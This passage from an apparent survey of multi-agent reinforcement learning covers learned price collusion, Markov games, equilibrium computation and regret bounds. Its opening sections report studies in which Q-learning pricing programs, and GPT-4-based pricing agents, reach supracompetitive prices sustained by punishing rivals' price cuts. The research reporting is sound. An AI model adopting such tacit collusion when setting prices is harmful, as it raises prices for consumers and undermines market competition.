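where π is the average profit per firm at the end of the run, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. If competition would earn each firm 100 and monopoly 150, a profit of 140 gives a Δ of 80%. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, running 1,000 simulations for each. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% everywhere.

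High prices could still result from a failure to learn, as in the loop of the prisoner's dilemma. To check, Calvano and colleagues held each rival's final strategy fixed, solved the resulting MDP, and compared the solution with the program's own strategy. At the settings they studied most closely, where the profit gain was 85%, both programs were playing best responses in about half of the runs. On average, a program's strategy was worth only 0.2% less than a best response.

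In a more telling test, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained programs to undercut its rival for a single period, by the amount most profitable in the short run. Both programs then went back to their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices then climbed back to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. When both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The program that had been forced to cut its price also priced low in the period after the forced cut, although its rival's last price had been high, which suggests that it had learned what follows a price cut.

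Economists call high prices collusion only when such rewards and punishments sustain them. The programs never learned to punish forever. They explored so much that each would eventually have cut its price by accident, and permanent punishment would then have trapped both at low prices.

Prices fell when the threat of punishment could not deter price cuts. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, settled near the competitive price. So did programs that placed little weight on the future. At a discount factor of 0.35, their profit gain was 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could account for up to 12%. Adding firms weakened collusion but did not end it, and the gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Collusion weakened most when a firm entered and left the market at random. The gain then fell below 60%, and cutting the price was profitable in a sizeable fraction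 of cases.

### How far the pricing result carries

The chief objection is that the programs take too long to learn. If they changed their prices once an hour, 850,000 periods would last 97 years, and even at one change a minute, about 19 months. A firm would have to leave its program experimenting with random prices for much of that time. On these and related grounds, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The version published in *Management Science* in 2026 accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's goals. It also objects that the experiments commit all the competitors to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that the timescale was an open issue, but pointed out that prices begin to rise long before the programs settle.

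The second dispute is about whether the collusion is genuine. As Calvano and colleagues recount, Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning firms restricted their output, which raises prices, and did so even more when they had no memory or foresight. Firms without memory or foresight cannot sustain high prices by threats, so this looks like a learning failure. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes raised a related concern in 2021 about programs that learn only about the price they have just charged. *Algorithmic Collusion*, the reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, attributes the difference to whether programs explore randomly or in a mechanical order, and maintains that programs exploring randomly learn genuinely collusive strategies. The forced price cut is good evidence for that in their own setting, but it tested programs that had finished learning, so it does not show how they would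 fare against a rival that kept adapting. Calvano and colleagues left open whether a rival could exploit the programs during training.

Language models weaken the objection about time, because they can set sensible prices without long training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, set prices in a similar simulated duopoly. They reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that they were avoiding price wars. Each agent saw the history of prices and its own earlier notes, so it could react to its rival without retraining.

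### Games in which independent learning converges

Independent learners have proven guarantees in some classes of games. Most of these guarantees are for policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities in a policy in whichever direction raises the agent's own value fastest.

One such class is the Markov potential game. Write Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for agent i's value when it follows policy πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ. The game is a Markov potential game if a single function Φ satisfies, for every agent, every starting state and every change of policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′,

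Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

In a Markov potential game, when an agent gains by changing its own policy, a function Φ of all the agents' policies rises by the same amount. If all the agents share one reward, Φ is their common value. Each agent's gradient is the part of Φ's gradient that concerns its own policy, so if all the agents take a small step at the same time, together they move uphill on Φ. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues proved in 2021 that independent policy gradient converges to an equilibrium in these games. Each agent's induced MDP keeps changing as the others learn, but Φ does not, so the proof uses Φ in place of the fixed MDP that a single-agent proof would use.

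The equilibrium may be a bad one. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma from the running example is a potential game, with a potential Φ of 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects, and 3 when both defect. Switching from cooperation to defection gains a player 2 against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and 1 against a defector (1 instead of 0), and Φ rises by the same amounts. Φ is highest at mutual defection, so memoryless gradient learners are guaranteed to end up there.

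In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, no such function is available and simple gradient learners can circle. In matching pennies, one player earns 1 if two coins match and the other earns 1 if they do not. Each learner keeps adjusting to the other's current strategy, so their strategies circle the equilibrium, where both play heads and tails with equal probability. Varying the learning rate can stop this. A variant called WoLF, for "win or learn fast", learns slowly while it is doing well and quickly while it is doing badly. Wunder and colleagues note that it always converges to an equilibrium in games with two players and two actions.

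Another solution is to have one player learn much more slowly than the other throughout. The fast player then stays close to a best response, so the slow player effectively earns what its policy would earn against the worst possible reply, which is a fixed function of that policy. In matching pennies, a slow player that shows heads with probability x earns the smaller of x and 1 − x against such a reply. This is highest at x = ½, where the slow player ends up. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved in 2020 that independent policy-gradient learners approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum Markov games if their learning rates differ enough, but neither player can arrange that difference alone.

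### Learning in phases

Arslan and Yüksel took a more direct approach and had every agent stand still while the others learn. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, describe the method and extend it. The agents are independent learners that observe the state and need not even know that other agents exist, but they do have to share a timetable that divides time into long phases. One phase works as follows:

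1. Each agent starts with a baseline policy, which assigns one action to each state. It keeps this policy for the whole phase, but with a small fixed probability it takes a random action instead.
2. Everybody's behaviour is now a fixed function of the state, so each agent faces an ordinary induced MDP. It runs Q-learning, and if the phase is long enough, its estimates are very likely to be close to the correct values.
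3. At the end of the phase, the agent uses its estimates to list the policies that are best replies, or nearly so, to what the others have been doing.
4. If its baseline policy is on the list, it keeps it. Otherwise it switches to a policy from the list with some probability, and with the remaining probability it stays put anyway.
5. It discards its Q-values, which describe a problem that may no longer exist, and the next phase begins.

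The reluctance to switch in step 4, which Yongacoglu and colleagues call inertia, prevents agents from staying mismatched because they keep switching at the same time. Suppose two agents in the matching game have chosen different actions. If both always switch to the best reply, they swap actions each time and never match. If each stays put with probability ½, then half of the time exactly one of them switches, and they match.

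This process reaches an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, where from any starting point some sequence of best replies, by one agent at a time, leads to an equilibrium. Common-reward team games belong to this class, but matching pennies does not. A team may still stop at a poor equilibrium, such as the outcome worth 2 in the penalty game. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore have each agent compare its result with the best of its recent phases. If it has done about as well, it tries a random policy with a very small probability γ (not the discount factor here). If it has done worse, it does so with a much larger probability κ. The team therefore leaves poor policies quickly and optimal ones rarely. If γ is small enough and the phases and the record of past results are long enough, the probability that the team is using an optimal policy in a late phase can be made as close to 1 as desired.

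The process can be very slow when agents have many policies. For an idealized version of it, Yongacoglu and colleagues give a lower bound on the long-run share of phases that agents spend on optimal policies. In the penalty game with k below zero, each agent has three policies, and the bound is above 99% with κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.0001. With ten states instead of one, each agent has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies. The same guarantee requires γ below about one in a trillion, and in the worst case the agents would need billions of phases to come across an optimal policy. The guarantee also covers only groups in which everyone follows the timetable. Customers, rival firms and the developers of other programs have no reason to keep their policies fixed while the agent learns.

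### Independent learners against centralized ones

When agents learn with neural networks instead of tables, the practical alternative to independent learning is centralized training, in which the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues reported in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that independent learners matched or beat the leading centralized methods of the time on a set of StarCraft combat tasks. This is surprising because centralized training removes much of the uncertainty about what the other agents are doing. The independent learners used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a policy can move in one update. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested that PPO copes well with some kinds of non-stationarity. This makes sense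 if every agent uses it, because the other agents' policies then change only a little at a time.

The tasks may also have been easy. Ellis and colleagues showed in 2022 that policies given only the time step could win a fair share of battles in many of the same scenarios. Agents that can win with a memorized routine have little need to adapt to one another.

Independent learning did much worse in a network-routing experiment reported in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues, 2022). Four of the eleven routers in a simulated network used deep Q-learning to learn where to forward requests for data. The network never changed and had only one stream of traffic. At every level of traffic, the learners still carried 10% to 36% less data than a simple rule that always takes the route with the shortest delay.

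To test whether non-stationarity was the cause, Tayeen and colleagues trained one router alone, with the others already forwarding correctly, and then trained it alongside a second learner. Its reward was lower and fluctuated more when the second router was learning too. This comparison overstates the effect of non-stationarity, because the second router also made mistakes while learning, which would have lowered the first router's reward even if the second router's policy had never changed. Delayed rewards and the routers' limited view of the network also hindered learning, and the experiment does not separate their effects from that of learning side by side.

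## What Markov games keep and lose

A Markov game remains stationary while its players learn because its transition function takes every player's action as an input instead of averaging over them. With two players, T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a and the other player takes action b.

Stationary rules alone do not bring back the theorems about MDPs. The Bellman equation also needs a way to turn the options in a state into a single value, and in an MDP this is the maximum over the agent's actions. In a two-player Markov game, a guess V about the values of the states gives each state a table of payoffs called a stage game, with one entry for each pair of actions:

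Q(s, a, b) = R(s, a, b) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

The agent controls only a, so it cannot pick the largest entry. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces the differences between MDPs and Markov games to the rule that replaces the maximum.

If all agents share one reward and a central controller chooses every action, the game is an MDP whose actions are joint actions, meaning combinations of the agents' individual actions. Taking the maximum over joint actions is then still correct, and every MDP theorem applies. Without a controller, the best joint policy is still an equilibrium, because an agent that gained by switching alone would raise everyone's reward, which is already as high as possible. But other equilibria may be much worse, as in the penalty game.

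### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent can value a stage game by the most it can guarantee itself, which gives a new Bellman operator:

(BV)(s) = maxₓ min_b Σₐ x(a) Q(s, a, b)

Here x is a probability distribution over the agent's actions. Taking the minimum means assuming that the other player responds to x with the action that is worst for the agent.

Shapley proved in 1953 that most of the MDP results carry over. As Garrido-Merchán states the theorem, B is a contraction with factor γ, its only fixed point V* is the value of the game, both players have stationary optimal policies, and value iteration converges to V*. The proof hardly differs from the one for MDPs. If each entry of a stage game changes by at most d, then the payoff that any given x guarantees changes by at most d, and so does the best guarantee. The maximum in an MDP also has this property, and the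 contraction proof needs nothing else from it. Shapley's own version had no discount factor. According to the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, his game ended after each step with probability at least p > 0, so the expected total is at most M / p if no payoff is larger than M.

The MDP theorem that some deterministic policy is optimal does not carry over to Markov games, where an optimal policy may have to randomize. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two states that alternate whatever the players do. In state 0 they play matching pennies, and the loser pays the winner 1. In state 1 the agent's first action earns 0 or 3, depending on the other player's choice, and its second earns 2 or −1. The agent can guarantee an average of 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1 by choosing between its actions with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, the game is worth 4.74 from state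 0 and 5.26 from state 1. The best deterministic policy guarantees only −5.26 from state 0, because an opponent that knows the policy wins every round of matching pennies.

Players in a zero-sum game don't need to randomize if they take turns and see each other's moves. Such a game always has a deterministic equilibrium, as Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) note in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*.

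### A guarantee against learning opponents

The value of a zero-sum game is also the agent's security value, and it holds even if the opponent keeps learning. Let x* be the agent's optimal policy. By the definition of V*, every opponent action b satisfies

Σₐ x*(a | s) [ R(s, a, b) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a, b) V*(s′) ] ≥ V*(s)

This inequality holds for each b separately, so it holds however the opponent chooses b, whether from a table of learned values or a record of the whole game. Applying the inequality again at each later state shows that the expected reward over n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected value of the state reached, is at least V*(s). The second term vanishes as n grows, so the agent's expected reward over the whole game is at least V*(s). The opponent's policy does not need to be stationary, but the opponent must not see the agent's random choice before making its own. Liu, Wang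 and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, state the same guarantee for games of fixed length, where the opponent's policy may depend on the entire history.

A policy can score well against one opponent and still lack this guarantee. In the two-state game, Garrido-Merchán considers an agent that plays its first action with probability 0.8 in both states, against an opponent that plays its first action with probability 0.25. From state 0 the agent earns 6.71, well above the value of 4.74, but the same policy would earn −1.26 against an opponent that had learned to exploit it.

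The guarantee can also cover exogenous drift. A robust MDP allows transition probabilities to vary within known limits, and it can be treated as a zero-sum game in which nature chooses the worst permitted probabilities. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, one action leads to an outcome worth 10 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and another leads to the same outcome with probability 0.7. The first action guarantees an expected value of 6 and the second guarantees 7, so a robust agent chooses the second.

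In a game that is not zero-sum, an agent can still compute a security value by treating all the others as a single opponent that wants to minimize the agent's reward. The agent can guarantee itself at least this value whatever the others do, but it may be far below what the agent could earn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always defecting guarantees the security value of 10, while cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns 30.

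### Minimax-Q

Littman's 1994 paper introduced minimax-Q, a version of Q-learning for zero-sum games. The agent stores a value for each state and pair of actions, and after each step it updates one of them:

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ maxₓ min_b′ Σₐ′ x(a′) Q(s′, a′, b′) ]

Minimax-Q differs from Q-learning only in adding the opponent's action b as an index and in how it values the next state, which requires solving a small linear program. Because the table is indexed by b, all the samples for one entry come from the same distribution, whatever the opponent is learning. The operator behind the update is a fixed contraction, so the estimates converge under the usual conditions. Szepesvári and Littman proved the general result in 1999.

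One of those conditions, that every pair of actions occurs infinitely often in every state, now depends partly on the opponent. If the opponent never uses some action, the agent can't learn the values of the pairs that include it. Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max algorithm, published in 2002, addresses this problem. According to Liu and colleagues, it achieves an average reward close to the equilibrium value even against an adversarial opponent.

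### The stag hunt

Outside zero-sum games, "optimal" can mean several different things. In the stag hunt, two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The agent can earn at most 4. Its security value is 3, because hunting hare earns 3 whatever the other hunter does. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium worth 4 to each, since neither gains by switching alone. Both hunting hare is another equilibrium, worth 3 to each. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability ¾ and earns 3 on average. In an MDP, the maximum value, the equilibrium value and the security value are all equal.

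An equilibrium policy can also fail when the other agent follows a policy from a different equilibrium. In a stag hunt, a hunter who goes for the stag gets nothing if the other goes for a hare. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other.

Hunting stag has a higher expected reward than hunting hare only if the other hunter hunts stag more than three quarters of the time. An independent learner whose partner is still choosing at random would value stag at 2 and hare at 3, so it would start hunting hare. Garrido-Merchán lists this tendency of noisy independent learners to settle on the safer equilibrium as one way single-agent reasoning fails in games.

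### Existence without uniqueness

Fink and Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that every discounted Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium. The proof uses a different kind of fixed point from Shapley's. Jin and colleagues use a map that illustrates the idea. Take any joint policy π, and let gᵢ(s, a) be the amount agent i would gain by taking action a once in state s and then returning to π, or 0 if it would gain nothing. The map changes each agent's policy to

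πᵢ′(a | s) = [ πᵢ(a | s) + gᵢ(s, a) ] / [ 1 + Σₐ′ gᵢ(s, a′) ]

The map shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. It leaves a joint policy unchanged exactly when no agent can gain by changing its own policy, so an unchanged joint policy is an equilibrium. The map is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such policy exists. Unlike Banach's theorem, Brouwer's does not guarantee that there is only one or that applying the map repeatedly leads to it.

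The number of equilibria also depends on what the state records. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with only one state, the only stationary equilibrium is for both players to defect, which earns each a total of 10. If the state records whether anyone has ever defected, there is another equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever. Each player earns 30 in this equilibrium and would earn only 14 by defecting first.

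### Nash-Q and its limits

Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q extends minimax-Q to games that are not zero-sum. It computes an equilibrium of the next state's stage game and uses each agent's payoff at that equilibrium in the update. If the stage game has several equilibria with different payoffs, all the agents need to select the same one.

Even with an agreed selection rule, the operator may not be a contraction. Suppose the other player alone chooses between two options worth 10 and 0 to the agent. If they are worth 1.01 and 1 to the other player, it picks the first and the agent gets 10. If the first is worth 0.99 to the other player instead, it picks the second and the agent gets 0. A change of 0.02 in the other player's payoff therefore changes the agent's value by 10. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because two options that are nearly equal for one player are nearly equal for the other.

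The convergence theorem for Nash-Q requires either that every stage game encountered has an outcome that is best for everyone, or that every one has a saddle point, as zero-sum games do. Garrido-Merchán notes that nobody can check this condition in advance and that it effectively limits the theorem to cooperative and zero-sum games.

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, found that correct action values may not be enough to recover the equilibrium policy. Their example has two players, two states and a discount factor of ¾. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and Player 2 chooses in state 2. "Keep" stays in the current state and "send" moves to the other one. The table gives the rewards and the action values at equilibrium.

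| Choice | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Player 1's action value | Player 2's action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1, Player 1 keeps** | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **State 1, Player 1 sends** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **State 2, Player 2 keeps** | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| **State 2, Player 2 sends** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

This game has no deterministic stationary equilibrium, although the players take turns. If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 prefers to send, but then Player 1 prefers to keep. If Player 1 always keeps, Player 2 prefers to keep, but then Player 1 prefers to send. In the only stationary equilibrium, Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 with probability 5/12.

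Each player's two options are worth 4 to it, so its own action values give it no reason to prefer one probability over another. But Player 1 is indifferent only if Player 2 sends with exactly the right probability, and the action values do not determine that probability. For example, if Player 1's reward for sending is raised to 0.25 and its reward when Player 2 keeps is raised to 3.25, all eight action values at equilibrium stay the same, but Player 2 must now send with probability ½. Sending now earns Player 1 more immediately, so Player 1 stays indifferent only if state 2 is worth less to it (5 instead of 5.33). If Player 2 still sent with probability 5/12, Player 1 would always send, and Player 2 would then want to change its policy too.

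Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same action values but a different equilibrium. They noted that storing state values as well might solve the problem, but they knew of no existing algorithm that did so.

They also tested value iteration on random games with simultaneous moves. It reached stationary equilibria less often as the number of states grew, and in 26% of the largest games none of the eight variants they tried reached one. But one variant found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In a cyclic equilibrium, the agents rotate through a fixed list of policies in step, so they need a shared clock. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997), in *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, had described a three-player game in which all equilibria are cyclic. Such a game cannot combine finitely many states and actions with discounted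 rewards, because Fink's theorem would then guarantee a stationary equilibrium.

### How hard equilibria are to compute

Good policies for a known MDP can be computed efficiently, but stationary equilibria of general Markov games probably cannot. Computing these equilibria is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method.

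Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a single round with two players and simultaneous moves. Jin and colleagues proved that finding a stationary equilibrium is also PPAD-hard in turn-taking games, where only one player has a choice at a time, even when each player controls one state and receives rewards in at most four. They found an efficient method for a narrower class, in which each player receives rewards only in a single state that it controls, and those rewards all have the same sign.

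Stationary equilibria remain hard to compute even under a weaker definition of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal gives each agent an action to take, and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. These equilibria are easy to compute for a single round. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that stationary ones are PPAD-hard to find in Markov games, even approximately, with two players and a discount factor of ½. Their proof uses games in which agents take turns, so a shared signal has no simultaneous actions to coordinate, and the weaker equilibrium is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. The result applies when no agent could gain by deviating, whatever state play starts from. If this must hold only for the game's usual starting states, hardness at a fixed approximation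 error depends on an unproven conjecture.

Much of the difficulty disappears if policies may depend on the time step. With a discount factor of 0.9, less than 1% of the possible total discounted reward comes after step 46. One can therefore solve step 46 as a single-round game, use its values to solve step 45, and continue back to the start. This efficiently produces an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium or, in turn-taking games, an approximate Nash equilibrium. The method cannot produce a stationary policy, which has to be the same at every step.

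Daskalakis and colleagues also showed that agents can learn such a time-dependent equilibrium without knowing the rules of the game, provided they all follow the same algorithm and share a source of randomness. The number of sample runs grows with the size of the largest action set of any one agent rather than with the number of combinations of all the agents' actions. The guarantee is still far from practical, because for a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the main factors in the bound come to 10¹⁶ runs before counting states and actions.

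*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness results to games in which one player controls all the transitions and the others affect only rewards. Earlier proofs did not apply to these games because they relied on control passing between players. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in them is still PPAD-complete, even when each player has only two actions. All these results concern the worst case as games grow, so they do not rule out solving a particular small game.

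### Equilibrium as a target

At an equilibrium in stationary policies, each agent faces a stationary induced MDP and already follows an optimal policy in it. Equilibrium therefore describes agents that have finished adapting and does not specify how an agent should act while the others are still learning.

Suppose the agent's partner in the stag hunt copies the agent's previous choice, and the agent has just hunted hare. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing to hunt hare earns a total of 30. Switching permanently to stag earns nothing in the first round and 4 in every later one, for a discounted total of 36. Hunting hare together is an equilibrium of the single round, but an agent that treated that outcome as fixed would miss the chance to change its partner's behaviour.

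Critics object more generally that equilibrium is the wrong target for a learning agent. Garrido-Merchán calls it inadequate for games that are not zero-sum, and points to theorems showing that agents whose learning rules ignore one another's payoffs cannot always converge to an equilibrium. Even in zero-sum games, equilibrium play can fail to exploit a predictable opponent. Liu and colleagues describe a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays rock for the first half of a match and paper for the second. The equilibrium policy chooses at random and breaks even on average, while an agent that noticed the pattern could win far more.

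Equilibrium play is usually defended as safe. An agent that exploits a rock-playing opponent by always playing paper will lose as soon as the opponent switches to scissors. Exploiting opponents can also be hard to learn. Liu and colleagues prove that if the agent sees only its opponent's actions, the number of episodes needed to match the best fixed policy can grow exponentially with episode length.

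That defence works for zero-sum games, but in the stag hunt, an agent that follows the equilibrium policy of hunting stag can earn 0. There, equilibrium is more useful for testing policies that agents have already settled on, as Calvano and colleagues did with their pricing programs. An agent deciding what to do now also needs a forecast of how the others will respond, which leader-follower solutions are meant to provide.

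| Theorem for MDPs | Two-player zero-sum games | General-sum games |
|---|---|---|
| There is one optimal value | Kept | Lost: equilibria can have different values |
| A stationary optimal policy exists | Kept | Weakened: a stationary equilibrium exists, but each policy is optimal only against the others |
| A deterministic optimal policy exists | Lost, except when players take turns | Lost, even when players take turns |
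| An optimal policy secures the optimal value | Kept, even against learning opponents | Weakened: an agent can secure only its security value |
| The Bellman operator is a contraction | Kept, with the minimax value replacing the maximum | Lost, except in special cases |
| Q-learning converges to the correct values | Kept, as minimax-Q | Lost in general: Nash-Q needs assumptions that nobody can check in advance |
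| Action values determine an optimal policy | Kept, by solving a stage game in each state | Lost |
| Good stationary policies are efficient to compute | Kept, for a fixed discount factor | Lost for stationary equilibria; weaker, time-dependent equilibria are efficient to compute |

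## Regret guarantees against drifting and reactive agents

Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by following some benchmark, usually the best policy in hindsight. Unlike equilibrium, which is a property of all the agents' policies together, regret measures how well one agent did. It can therefore be used even when the other agents are irrational or still learning.

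Regret over T rounds is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A regret of 10√T, for example, averages 1 per round after 100 rounds but only 0.01 after a million. If regret is linear, the agent keeps losing about the same amount per round however long it learns. A low-regret guarantee is only as useful as its benchmark, and a benchmark that suits exogenous drift can be badly misleading when the other agents react.

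### Drift with a limit on total change

If the rules drift, there may be no single policy that is good throughout. Dynamic regret therefore compares the agent with a sequence of policies, each the best for the rules in force at the time.

No agent can keep dynamic regret low if the rules may change completely at every step, so the theorems limit the total amount of change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use two limits, which they call variation budgets:

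B_r = Σₜ max | Rₜ₊₁(s, a) − Rₜ(s, a) |

B_p = Σₜ max Σₛ′ | Pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, a) − Pₜ(s′ | s, a) |

Here Rₜ and Pₜ are the reward and transition functions at step t, and each maximum is over all states and actions. The agent uses a sliding window, estimating rewards and transition probabilities from only the last W steps.

The choice of W is easiest to follow in a problem with one state and a few actions, where only the rewards can drift. Each change distorts the agent's estimates until the old data have left the window, which adds about B_r W to the regret in total. A shorter window makes the estimates noisier, and this noise adds about T / √W. The two terms are equal when W is about (T / B_r)^(2/3), and dynamic regret is then of order B_r^(1/3) T^(2/3). Over a million rounds with a budget of 1, the window is about 10,000 rounds long and the regret is about 0.01 per round. With a budget of 1,000,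 the window shrinks to 100 rounds and the regret rises to 0.1 per round. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, which then guarantees nothing.

With several states, a plain sliding window can fail. Cheung and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions in each. One action moves the agent to the other state, the other leaves it where it is, and the actions swap roles from time to time. Suppose they swap every 100 steps, the window covers 400 steps, and the agent nearly always happens to choose the action that currently does nothing. Its data for the first state can then show one action moving it once in 101 tries and the other never moving it in 99. The agent concludes that it can hardly leave the state, although one of the actions would always take it out immediately. Cheung and colleagues solve this by having the agent also consider transition probabilities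 somewhat further from its data than sampling error justifies. Their regret bound is of order (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) T^(3/4), multiplied by factors for the size of the problem.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, obtained a better bound for an agent that does not know how much the rules will change. If the run consists of L stretches with fixed rules, and the changes between them add up to Δ, dynamic regret is at most of order

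min { √(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T }

up to logarithmic factors. Even an agent that knew L and Δ in advance could not improve on this order. In an MDP that never resets, the agent needs some extra information, such as a limit on how long it takes to get from any state to any other, or it pays an additional T^(3/4).

Their method runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm for periods of different lengths. Short runs detect large changes quickly, while long runs detect small ones. The agent restarts from scratch if a copy earns clearly more than the algorithm's estimate of the maximum possible reward, which suggests that some policy has improved. It also restarts if it earns clearly less than the algorithm predicted.

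Because of the constants in the proof, this result is meaningful only for very long runs. Over a million rounds, the published formula has the agent restart only after an average reward shortfall of more than 5 or an even larger surplus. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither can happen. Only the rule for scheduling the copies still has any effect, and *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) describes that rule as essentially random.

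### When the agent causes the change

Both papers exclude environments that change in response to the learner. Cheung and colleagues assume that the rules vary "independently of the policy", and Wei and Luo assume that the environment fixes all T reward functions before the first round.

Without that assumption, the amount of change depends on the agent. For example, if the agent alternates between cooperating and defecting against tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat alternates too. The reward for defecting then jumps between 5 and 1 every round, for a total change of about 4T. If the agent always defects, the reward falls from 5 to 1 once, and the total change is 4. An agent that is still experimenting can therefore use up any budget through its own actions.

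Even when the total change is small, low regret does not help if the benchmark is wrong. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, defecting is the best reply in each round taken separately, so an agent that always defects has zero dynamic regret. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 in each round when defecting in that round would have earned 5, so its dynamic regret over T rounds is 2T, yet it earns almost three times as much in total as the defector.

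### External regret and policy regret

To count the neighbour's reaction, the benchmark has to include what the neighbour would have done if the agent had behaved differently. Let u(a, b) be the agent's reward when it plays a and the neighbour plays b. Let fₜ be the neighbour's response rule, which takes the agent's moves so far and returns the neighbour's move in round t. If the agent plays a₁, a₂ and so on, then

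External regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁))

Policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, fₜ(a, …, a)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁))

The second sum, the agent's actual total reward, is the same in both definitions. External regret evaluates each fixed action a against the moves the neighbour actually made, while policy regret evaluates it against the moves the neighbour would have made if the agent had played a from the start. In a Markov game, policies replace actions, and the value of a whole episode replaces u.

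Over T rounds against tit-for-tat, without discounting and with T even, three simple policies compare as follows.

| Agent's policy | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3T | 2T | 0 |
| **Alternates, starting with defection** | 2.5T | 0.5T | 0.5T |
| **Always defects** | T + 4 | 0 | 2T − 4 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates only in the first round against the agent that always defects. Always cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 3 in total, so the agent's external regret is zero. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have too, and the agent would have earned 3T. It earned T + 4, so its policy regret is 3T − (T + 4) = 2T − 4. Over 100 rounds, it earns 104 instead of 300.

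External regret ranks these three policies in the reverse order of what they earn. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts. Under exogenous drift, the rule fₜ does not depend on the agent's moves, so external regret and policy regret are equal. Policy regret is harder to keep low when the neighbour reacts, because the agent never observes how the neighbour would have responded to a different history.

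### The unforgiving partner

If, instead of playing tit-for-tat, the partner cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever, an agent that first defects in round k gains 2 in that round. After that, it can earn at most 1 per round instead of 3, so its policy regret is at least 2(T − k) − 2.

Suppose the agent cooperates for nine rounds of a 1,000-round game and defects from the tenth on. It earns 1,022, while permanent cooperation would have earned 3,000, so its policy regret is 1,978. Its external regret is only 18, which is what it lost by cooperating in the first nine rounds.

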